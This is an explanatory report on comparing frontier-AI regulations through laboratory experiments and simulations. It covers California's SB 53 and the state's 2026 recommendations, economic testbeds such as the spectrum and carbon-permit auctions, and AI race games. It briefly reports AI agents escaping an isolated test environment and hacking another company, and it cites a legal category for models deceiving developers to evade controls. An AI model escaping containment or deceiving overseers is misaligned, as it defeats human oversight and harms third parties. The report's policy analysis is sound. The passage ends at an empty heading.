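# Testing rules for frontier AI in laboratory experiments and simulations

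## Which rules for frontier AI need comparing, and what field data exist?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The European Union and several American states have passed laws aimed at these companies because legislators worry that the models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks without human direction, or escape their developers' control. Most of the duties in the American laws are to inform the public or a regulator. Newer proposals would also let a government cap part of what a company spends on development.

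Nobody yet knows which of these approaches makes developers more careful, or with what drawbacks. One way to find out is to try the rules on a small scale before adopting them, in what researchers call a testbed. Volunteers could make decisions for money under different rules, software agents could play the companies in a simulation, or officials could act out a crisis in a policy game. Governments already use work of this general kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned before the state passed its current law, drew on modelling and simulations as well as history and empirical research. How useful a testbed would be depends on what the rules are and how much people can already learn from existing laws.

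### Three kinds of rule

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information, typically a safety framework that explains how the company will look for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A reporting rule requires the developer to tell a regulator about incidents or risks, often in confidence. A spending limit caps the money or computing power ("compute") that the developer may use to make its models more capable.

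| | What the developer must do | Who sees the information | What follows a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments | Anyone | In California, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
| Reporting rule | Tell a regulator about serious incidents by a deadline; in California, also send regular risk summaries | The regulator, which in California may pass incident reports to other public bodies | In California, the same penalty | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
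| Spending limit | Keep money or compute below a ceiling, and show that it has done so | The regulator or an auditor | Undecided | Proposed only |

Existing laws set thresholds for computing power and revenue that are easy to mistake for spending limits. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. These numbers only determine whom the law covers. A company that has passed 10^26 operations may go on to 10^27 or 10^28 if it can pay for the chips, and only the paperwork it owes changes. Under a spending limit, exceeding the number would itself be a violation.

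### What the laws require

SB 53 contains both disclosure and reporting rules. Its disclosure rules require a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of these risks, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what it removed and why.

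The company must also comply with the framework it has written. This makes the disclosure rule stricter than a duty only to publish, although the company still decides what the framework requires.

Any frontier developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks that arise when they use their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

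California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to publish or report, or that makes false statements about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenues above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

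New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine American and international frameworks. The Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted a law, SB 315, in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical in the three states, except that Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

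The European Union's 2024 AI Act has an accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose models. CSIS describes this regime as broader than any American state law. It covers smaller models, lets regulators directly designate a model as a systemic risk, and extends to harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Its deadlines for reporting incidents vary with severity. CSIS does not list a spending limit among the elements common to the nine frameworks.

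### California's November 2026 recommendations

The push for stronger rules in California followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider definition of reportable incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

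The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency that drew on the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom's office presented it on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement lists baseline standards that the state, rather than the companies, would set, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and authority to shut a model down in an emergency. It also proposes a "power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

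The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would also have to report any loss of control, even if it harmed no one.

Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, also gives the fullest account of the cap. Companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could limit the fraction that goes to AI systems doing AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. Of the state's proposals, this is the closest to a spending limit, but it wouldn't limit a company's total computing power, so a company could double its automated research if it also doubled its other computing. The legislature would also only be giving the state the power to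 impose a cap, which it might never use.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying coverage by the Anadolu news agency, notes that the recommendations are not binding until legislators act on them, and the legislature was not due back until 7 December. The cap looks the most likely to be dropped, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report and named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority but, as Wiblin points out, not the cap. A California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028.

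Another idea for slowing development is even further from being a legal requirement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws have asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. Anyone can now study how companies respond to disclosure and reporting rules, because those rules exist, but there is no field experience of spending limits, which have only been proposed.

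### What data the laws have produced

Supporters of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, present it partly as a way to gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early risks locking in bad policy, while acting late leaves society exposed. They argue that the law can ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. People disagree about how much evidence a legislature should wait for. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the state "the test bed for frontier model governance".

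Few field data are available so far. Anyone can read the published frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, and can check whether a company has posted them and how often it revises them, but this is only indirect evidence of how companies behave. The incident reports and quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is required to produce anonymised, aggregated reports on incidents only from 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, the public therefore has no official count of incidents under the law and no official measure of compliance.

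The first count may not be very informative. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only where catastrophic risk has materially increased. A year with many alarming events could therefore produce a report with almost no incidents. When the Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That figure is a plaintiff's claim. CBS News describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and doesn't mention a penalty under SB 53. The complaint also argues that the true extent of the company's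 violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Why the laws allow little causal comparison

Better data would help but would not settle which rule works. A simple experiment shows what is missing. Suppose 200 volunteers each run an imaginary AI company and must decide whether to pay for a safety test that will delay their product. A computer shuffles their names and places 100 of them under a disclosure rule, which requires them to publish whether they ran the test. The other 100 may keep this private. The disclosure rule is the treatment, and the shuffling is random assignment. If 70 people in the disclosure group and 50 in the other group pay for the test, the estimated effect of the rule is 20 percentage points.

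Random assignment matters because each volunteer has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the rule and Y(0) without it, and the experimenter sees only one of them. The average effect of the rule is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0) over all volunteers. Because chance decides who gets the rule, cautious and reckless people should be about equally common in both groups, so the group without the rule can be used to estimate what the other group would have done without it. A study has internal validity when the treatment caused the measured difference. Random assignment is the most dependable way to achieve this, but a badly run experiment can still lose internal validity, for instance if the instructions to one group hint at the "right" answer.

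Frontier AI regulation differs from this case in almost every way, starting with the very small number of companies. In the experiment above, the usual margin of error around the 20 points is about 13 points either way. With five companies in each group and the same rates of testing, the margin would be roughly 59 points, wide enough to hide a very large effect in either direction.

There is also no control group. SB 53 covers any company that does business in California and has a model above the threshold, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. A researcher could instead compare the same companies before and after January 2026, but too much else changed at the same time. Ziosi and colleagues point to striking advances in AI capabilities in the year after the law passed,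 and to the documentation of risks that had been hypothetical. If incidents rose, the cause might have been more capable models, closer attention to incidents, or the law itself.

The overlap between the laws makes it even harder to compare one kind of rule with another. California, New York and Illinois each combine public frameworks with incident reporting. A company subject to the disclosure rule is therefore also subject to the reporting rule, and no amount of data on its behaviour can separate their effects. Illinois' compulsory audits offer some variation between states, but large developers may well adopt them nationwide.

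Many of the practices also came before the laws. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and 20 leading AI companies had signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. So if companies behaved much the same after SB 53, that would be weak evidence about whether frameworks are useful, because it would mostly reflect the added effect of making an existing practice compulsory.

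The harms that matter most are also rare. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of going ten years without one would rise from about 82 percent to 90 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome either way, so it wouldn't show that the rule had worked. Researchers therefore have to study lesser incidents, but the rule can change how many of those are recorded. If California starts counting every loss of control, its totals will probably jump even if the models are no more dangerous than before.

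Laboratory experiments can remove several of these obstacles. Researchers can recruit hundreds of participants and leave some of them without any rule. They can also impose disclosure without reporting, or test a spending limit that no government has enacted. But the findings may lack external validity, meaning that they may not hold for other people, settings, stakes or versions of the rule. The volunteers in the example answer to no shareholders and stand to lose perhaps a few dollars. The 20-point effect might be real among them but absent among executives with a product worth billions to ship.

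## How does a laboratory testbed compare rules before they exist?

Since at least the 1980s, economists have tested rules in the laboratory before governments adopted them. The philosopher Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, lists experiments on airport landing slots, inland shipping, gas pipelines and the pricing of a space station. Because the volunteers were not airlines or gas companies, the researchers used payments to control what each one wanted, and then changed only the rule.

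### The parts of an experiment

The method owes most to Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for laboratory work on markets. He divides an experiment into an environment, an institution and an outcome. The environment covers the participants' goals, costs and resources, and what they know at the start. The institution is the set of rules they act under, including any penalties and how someone enforces them. The outcome is what the participants then do, so it depends on both:

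outcome = f(environment, institution)

To compare a disclosure rule with no rule, a researcher gives both groups the same environment and changes only the institution.

Testing rules in the laboratory can produce surprises. A column on the economics website VoxEU describes experiments on markets in which buyers discover a product's quality only after paying for it. Letting buyers choose their sellers made the market much more efficient, because sellers who cheated lost customers. Adding price competition then reduced efficiency, although many economists would expect it to improve the market further.

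Outside the laboratory, much of the environment is hidden from a regulator, including what a safety test costs an AI company. The company may have reasons to exaggerate that cost. If it skips the test, the regulator can't easily tell whether the rule was too weak or the test too expensive.

### How payment creates a miniature firm

Smith's solution is induced value, which means giving participants chosen goals by paying them according to their decisions. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, explains it with a buyer of a made-up good. The experimenter promises to pay the buyer R(q) dollars for q units, and the buyer must purchase them from other participants at a price p. The buyer therefore keeps

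R(q) − pq.

If each extra unit earns less than the one before, the buyer does best by purchasing until the next unit would earn exactly its price, or R′(q) = p. This holds however much the buyer cares about money, as long as they prefer more to less. The experimenter has therefore created a demand for the good and knows exactly what it is.

Smith denies that this is artificial. A share in a company is also a piece of paper with no use of its own, and people want it because it gives them a claim to money.

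The method works only under certain conditions, which Guala takes from Smith's later papers:

- **Nonsatiation:** participants always prefer more of the reward to less.
- **Saliency:** the reward rises with good outcomes in the experiment and falls with bad ones. A flat fee for turning up wouldn't do this.
- **Dominance:** the reward outweighs the effort and boredom of taking part. Smith paid traders an extra five cents per transaction partly for this reason.
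- **Privacy:** participants know only their own payoffs, so that envy or generosity doesn't affect their choices.

Guala gives an example with 30 sellers and 30 buyers, each of whom can trade one unit. Twenty sellers have a cost of 10 tokens and ten have a cost of 30. Ten buyers can redeem a unit for 35 tokens and the other twenty for 15. The experimenter exchanges the tokens for cash at the end.

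The best result is for the 20 cheap sellers to supply the ten keenest buyers and ten of the others, at a price of 15. The units are then worth 500 tokens to the buyers and cost 200 to supply, a gain of 300. If all 30 pairs traded, the units would be worth 650 but cost 500, so the gain would be only 150 and the market would be half as efficient despite ten more trades. An experimenter can work this out because she assigned the values and costs, whereas an observer of a real market would see only prices and sales.

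Experimenters can use the same method to create a miniature AI company. Suppose a participant's product earns 100 tokens. A safety test costs 15 tokens, and an untested product has a 20 percent chance of an accident that costs its maker 50. The participant keeps 90 tokens on average by skipping the test and 85 by paying for it. A disclosure rule would let customers, played by other participants, see who has tested. If they pay more than 5 tokens extra for a tested product, testing becomes more profitable.

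The experimenter knows that 5 tokens is the tipping point, which no regulator of a real company would know. But she created it by choosing the cost of the test and the damage from an accident. If the test cost 40 tokens, the same rule might change nothing. We can therefore learn little about the rule in general from one set of numbers, and a useful testbed has to include many.

Smith's calculation for the buyer involves no luck, but the AI company in this example could have an accident. A cautious participant may prefer a certain 85 tokens to a gamble worth 90 on average. The payments don't control how cautious people are, so the experimenter no longer knows exactly what each participant wants. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair.

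An experimenter can keep a firm's earnings secret even when the rule under test makes other information public, such as whether the firm has tested. Guala points out that real markets seldom have this kind of privacy. Experimenters impose it to make the experiment fit the theory.

### Plott's two questions

Charles Plott of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) turned these methods into a way of testing policy. His *Experimental Methods in Economics and Political Science* compares the work to engineering. The researcher builds a decision process from basic theory, lets real people use it under controlled conditions, and adjusts it when something goes wrong. Plott asks whether the resulting rule does what its designers intended in a simple case, and whether it does so for the reasons they had in mind.

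Plott and his co-authors asked both questions in a study of school transport, *A Testbed Experiment of a (Smart) Market Based, Student Transportation Policy* (Lee, Maron and colleagues, 2017). A school for disabled children in Victoria, Australia, relied on government buses, and some children spent up to four hours on them. Under the proposed replacement, parents would use government grants to buy rides from local transport firms. An ordinary market might fail because a half-empty van costs almost as much to run as a full one. The researchers therefore had a computer collect bids for rides and offers of vehicles, then choose the combination with the greatest value after costs.

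The researchers also had to decide when the bidding should end. A countdown that restarted with every new bid would encourage people to bid promptly, but participants could keep the auction open forever with bids that changed nothing. So they added a second clock that restarted only when the computer changed who would travel in which vehicle. The auction ended when either clock reached zero. A testbed can't run without such details, which written regulations often leave out.

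The auction was highly efficient, and participants behaved much as standard models of strategic bidding predict. But Lee and colleagues had simplified the problem by keeping the buyers' bids fixed and leaving out children who needed a wheelchair or a supervisor. They describe a testbed as a first step towards a field trial, which would include these complications.

Plott's question about reasons is especially important for rules on AI. If more of the miniature AI companies pay for the safety test under the disclosure rule, it may be because customers pay extra for tested products, or because the participants have guessed what the experimenter hopes to see. Testing rises in both cases, but only the first explanation gives any reason to expect the effect in a real market. To distinguish between them, the researcher could add a group that must publish its test results where no customer will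 see them. If testing rises just as much in that group, the customers are not the cause.

### The spectrum auctions of 1994

The sale of American radio licences is the best-known case of an experiment that came before a rule. *Building economic machines* (Guala, 2001) calls it one of the few pieces of economic engineering that other countries have widely praised and copied. Before 1994 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) often allocated licences by lottery. *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions* (Ferreira) reports that economists had recommended auctions since at least 1959. But the licences were hard to sell because a licence for one region was worth more to a company that also held neighbouring ones, and nobody knew exactly what any of them was worth.

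Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes experiments at several stages of the FCC's work on its auctions. While the FCC was writing the rules, researchers tested the broad options. They ran experiments again during software development, and Plott credits these with several important contributions. When the first auctions took place, the staff running them used what the researchers had learnt in the laboratory to manage and interpret the bidding.

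According to Knowt's *Guala 2001*, an unsigned set of study notes, the telephone company Pacific Bell hired Plott's team in 1993. The first experiments compared a combinatorial auction, in which companies bid for packages of licences, with a continuous ascending auction, in which they bid for individual licences and the price rises until nobody will go higher. The FCC chose a version of the ascending design in which bidding on all the licences stays open at once, so that a company can switch to another region if the first becomes too expensive. Pacific Bell's role matters for AI because a developer could likewise pay for experiments on the rules it will have to follow.

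The FCC made some changes only during the auctions. In an early sale of paging licences, bidders wanted to hide whether they had placed a bid, so some went to the bidding booth and pretended to bid. But real bidders asked for written confirmation, which an assistant had to fetch in full view of the room, and this showed who had bid. In round 18 the FCC let everyone ask for a confirmation slip. Even then, according to a consultant whom Guala quotes, staff folded the slip differently for real and fake bids.

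The FCC went on using experiments. When it was developing package bidding for a later sale, *Plan and Procedures for the Experimental Testing*, by the contractor Cybernomics, proposed testing the actual software with participants. They would earn money for outbidding one another and a bounty for any programming error they found, which would give them a reason to look for weaknesses in the system. According to *Veconlab*, a summary of a research grant, Charles Holt and Jacob Goeree refined another version of package bidding in the laboratory, and the FCC used it for one block of licences in 2008.

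Ferreira puts the proceeds of the 1994 programme at about $20 billion. Revenue alone doesn't show that the licences went to the companies that valued them most, because those values remained private. Bidders also caused problems by making sudden large bids to scare off rivals and by retaliating against competitors in other regions. In 1997 the FCC moved to fine Mercury PCS $650,000 for using the last digits of its bids to send messages. Looking back over 12 years of auctions, David Porter and Vernon Smith noted that such tactics may have surprised the FCC but "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments", as *FCC Auction Design* reports. If so, the experiments had provided a useful warning, although it is easier to pick out the right warning afterwards.

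### The carbon-permit auctions

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) began as an agreement among ten north-eastern American states to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Each plant needs a permit for every ton it emits, and the number of permits is the cap. The European Union had given away nearly all of its early permits, whereas every RGGI state agreed to auction at least a quarter of its permits and several planned to auction all of theirs. The states therefore needed an auction design, and they had little experience to draw on.

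Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2007), in *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*, tested the main candidate auction designs. In a sealed-bid auction, each company submits its bids once without seeing the others. In a clock auction, the price rises in steps and companies state how many permits they still want at each price. The team also compared charging each winner its own bid with charging all winners the same price.

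Collusion was a particular concern, because the same power companies would meet at every auction and could gain by agreeing to hold prices down. The clock auction raised less money than the sealed-bid formats, whether or not the experimenters let bidders talk. In a clock auction, bidders can see at each step whether their rivals are cutting back as agreed. They also need to agree only on quantities, because the clock sets the price.

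The states held quarterly auctions with sealed bids and a single price for all winners. Resources for the Future's *How Should Emissions Allowance Auctions Be Designed* describes the initial design as largely consistent with the researchers' advice. Besides relying on this design to prevent collusion, the states were looking into ways to monitor the market, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment (2008).

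The first auction, in September 2008, offered more than 12 million permits. The University of Virginia reported that day that Shobe expected them to sell for between $2 and $7 each, and they sold for $3.07. By late 2010 the price had fallen to the auction's minimum of just under $2, because the plants were emitting much less than the cap allowed. The states later cut the cap by 45 percent.

The auction itself had worked, but the states had created too many permits, and the experiments were not designed to test the number of permits. Similarly, researchers might find the ideal deadline and penalty for reporting AI incidents, but these would achieve little if the rule defined an incident as narrowly as SB 53 does.

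### What the spectrum experiments established

In *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, Guala (2005) admires the spectrum auctions but draws a limited conclusion from them. He says that this kind of design work offers the best possible conditions for applying a laboratory result outside the laboratory, because the designers can make the outside world resemble the laboratory. The FCC controlled who could bid, what they could see and when they could act. Economists assume that each bidder is rational and knows that the others are too, and the companies made this assumption more plausible by hiring game theorists to advise them.

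On this account, the experiments supported a particular combination of rules and software, used by well-advised bidders. They didn't show that companies generally behave as economic theory assumes, or that the same auction would succeed elsewhere. After other European countries held less successful sales, Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer, who designed a British auction that raised £22.5 billion in 2000, warned against taking a design "off the shelf". In *How To Build An Auction Machine*, Morett (2019) similarly gives the experimenters' practical knowledge part of the credit for the American auctions.

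*Experimental Localism and External Validity* (Guala, 2003) argues that a researcher can extend a laboratory finding to a specific setting outside the laboratory after checking whether the differences between the two settings matter. When the outside world can't be rearranged, the researcher can change the laboratory to resemble it more closely. For AI rules, changing the laboratory is usually the only option, since no legislature can make companies act like participants in an experiment.

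### Is a testbed like a wind tunnel?

VoxEU's column compares an economic testbed to a wind tunnel, where carmakers study a design before they build it. It describes experiments as a far from perfect check on policy, but a bargain compared with the more than €10 billion that Germany spent on ineffective labour-market programmes. Their low cost is a good reason to run them, but it doesn't establish how much to trust their results.

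Economists have no formula for converting a student's choice over 15 tokens into a company's choice over a billion dollars. Engineers trust wind tunnels because they do have a way to adjust for size. Air flows around a small model much as it does around a full-sized car if the two have the same Reynolds number, which is the air's density times its speed times the object's length, divided by the air's viscosity. A quarter-sized model therefore needs air moving four times as fast.

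An auction can partly avoid this problem because its designers can install almost the same software that they tested. Bidders enter a number in a box, and the computer rejects any number that breaks the rules. Real companies still find tricks, as Mercury did with the last digits of its bids, and politics still affects the design. Guala gives the example of entry fees. A high fee can keep serious bidders from dropping out too early, but governments worry that nobody will turn up, and a seemingly minor concession on the fee may cost the treasury billions.

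A disclosure duty leaves far more to the company's discretion. In the laboratory, a computer can publish a firm's test result automatically and correctly, but under SB 53 the company decides which tests to run and summarises the results in its own words. A company's lawyers will also interpret the law, and its lobbyists may change a law's wording before it passes. A laboratory rule that reveals every skipped test may therefore have little in common with a law that lets companies publish 40 pages of carefully worded prose. Any benefit found in the laboratory is better read as an estimate of what perfectly honest disclosure could achieve.

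Some parts of AI rules are also closer to auction software, such as a 48-hour reporting deadline, the chance of an audit, or the list of people who can read a report. A testbed can copy these fairly exactly. Researchers could also borrow Cybernomics' bounty and pay participants to satisfy the wording of a draft duty while hiding the information it is meant to reveal. This could find some loopholes while legislators still had time to change the text, though it would not show how often AI companies would use them.

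## How can a race between AI developers be reproduced in an experiment?

Unlike the miniature AI company in the last section, real developers have competitors, and each may fear that stopping to test its model will let a rival release one first. Researchers study this pressure with an AI race game, in which players can go faster by neglecting safety and whoever gets furthest wins a prize. The game's designer has to decide how much speed a player gains by neglecting safety and who is harmed when something goes wrong. Theorists have made these choices differently, and they disagree about when regulation helps.

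### Two models of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two teams that need W rounds of work to achieve supremacy in some field of AI. In each round a team works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed s, so a team that is always unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. The teams share a small income b in every round, and the winner also receives a much larger prize B. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. This happens with probability p_r if the team is unsafe in every round, and with half that probability if it is unsafe half the time.

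If the prize is close, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe teams finish together, so each expects B/2W per round of work. Two unsafe teams share the prize sooner but may lose it, which gives each of them (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Both teams therefore do better with safety if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, this means any risk above 33 percent. But a lone unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so the teams may not choose safety even when it would benefit them both. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. An unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins half a prize and nothing. Because of this three-to-one advantage, safe work spreads only if

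p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78 percent in the same example. Between 33 and 78 percent the teams end up unsafe although both would prefer that neither was. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful there. At higher risks the teams are careful anyway, and at lower risks a safety rule would only slow them down. With more than two teams the dilemma zone grows, since a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

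The argument against regulating at low risk depends heavily on whose welfare counts. In this model, social welfare is the average payoff of the teams, which leaves out harm to the public. A company might reasonably accept a 20 percent chance of a setback even when that risk is terrible for its neighbours.

The model also includes a simple form of regulation. With probability p_fo, an unsafe team is caught and earns nothing in that round. This monitoring matters mainly when the prize is far away and teams depend on their income from each round. When the prize is close, losing one round's income matters little compared with winning.

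*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

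If the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though each expects a loss from achieving AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda's explanation is that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

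The economists examine four policy levers:

- **Consolidation:** fewer firms would put less of the industry's resources into speed.
- **Limits on resources such as computing power:** these delay AGI, but their effect on its safety depends on the number of firms.
- **Commitments:** a firm that convincingly promises to go slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.
- **A cautious public project:** a government developer that puts safety first could also make private firms more careful.

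The result on resources poses the biggest problem for proposals to limit spending. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. In that case, a spending limit could delay AGI but make it less safe. Whether today's industry is below the critical number of firms depends on things that are very hard to measure, including how likely a catastrophe is.

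Theory doesn't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn, one of the same three economists, had earlier built a model of dangerous technologies in which adding players reduces recklessness (Polborn 2025). This uncertainty is a good reason to run experiments, but an experimenter who copies one model into the laboratory also copies its assumptions.

### An earlier race in the laboratory

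Economists ran laboratory experiments on races long before they worried about AI. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of patent races by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in which firms invest in research over several stages and the first to finish gets the patent. According to the theory, a firm that pulls ahead should invest more than its rival, and the rival should invest less as the gap widens, until the leader is almost a monopolist.

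The participants mostly didn't behave as the theory predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not tend towards monopoly. Tied players did invest more as the finish approached, as predicted, but Zizzo suspected that this reflected a broader, unexplained tendency for players to invest more as they progressed. He concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

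A model of an AI race could fail in the same way, even if its mathematics is correct. But Zizzo's players paid money for speed, and players in a patent race don't have to choose between speed and safety. The AI race game adds that choice.

### The 2026 experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned Han's model into a game for pairs of volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer played a company competing for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI.

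In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe move took it forward 1.5 steps. The players also earned experimental currency, which depended on both choices:

| Player's move | Earnings if the rival plays Safe | Earnings if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe move earned 1.4 units more than a Safe one, whatever the rival did. The player with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied received 50 each.

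Every race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the computer ended the race with a probability of 20 percent, so players couldn't plan for a known last round. This gives an expected average of nine rounds. The instructions wrongly gave the average as ten, which the researchers noticed only when they analysed the data. The actual races averaged 9.56 rounds.

Unsafe moves could cost the winner everything. At the end of the race, the winner faced a setback with probability

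maximum risk × Unsafe moves ÷ all moves.

For example, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who won after playing Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of a setback. A setback took away the prize and all the player's other earnings from the race. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but outright losers faced none. The researchers ran the game with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent and changed nothing else.

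Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their decisions. Winning the race earned 100 units, worth £2. The extra 1.4 units from an Unsafe move were worth less than 3 pence.

### What the payoffs encouraged

From these payoffs we can work out what a player should expect from simple strategies in a race of average length. Two players who are always Safe tie for the prize, and each earns

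50 + (9 × 1) = 59 units.

A player who is always Unsafe against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize but may lose it:

(1 − maximum risk) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − maximum risk) × 121.6 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han derive the same expressions in their supplement. The table below also includes two players who are both always Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe (each) | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Both always Unsafe (each) |
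|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always playing Unsafe is clearly the better strategy against a Safe rival. This advantage disappears at about 51.5 percent, so at 60 and 90 percent a player who is certain the rival will stay Safe does better by staying Safe too. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who always plays Safe loses the race and earns 5.4 units, while one who always plays Unsafe earns 27.2 units at a risk of 60 percent and 6.8 units at 90 percent. At the two higher risks, the better strategy therefore depends on what the player expects the rival to do.

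Players could also mix their moves, which weakens the incentive to be safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds beats a rival who is always Safe by half a step. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, this player has about a 7 percent chance of a setback and expected earnings of about 103 units. Raising the maximum to 90 percent increases the chance of a setback to 10 percent and lowers expected earnings to about 99 units, which is still far more than the 59 units from a tie. The increase therefore hardly affects a player who has noticed this, which may be one reason why it hardly affected behaviour.

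Sparing the loser also means that a player can do better by losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and both players choose Unsafe in every round, except that one of them starts with Safe. After nine rounds, this player is half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect only 11.8. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that when the risk is this high, deliberately staying behind is safer than winning. An AI company couldn't protect itself from a rival's catastrophe by coming second, at least in the world that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues describe.

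### Who took part

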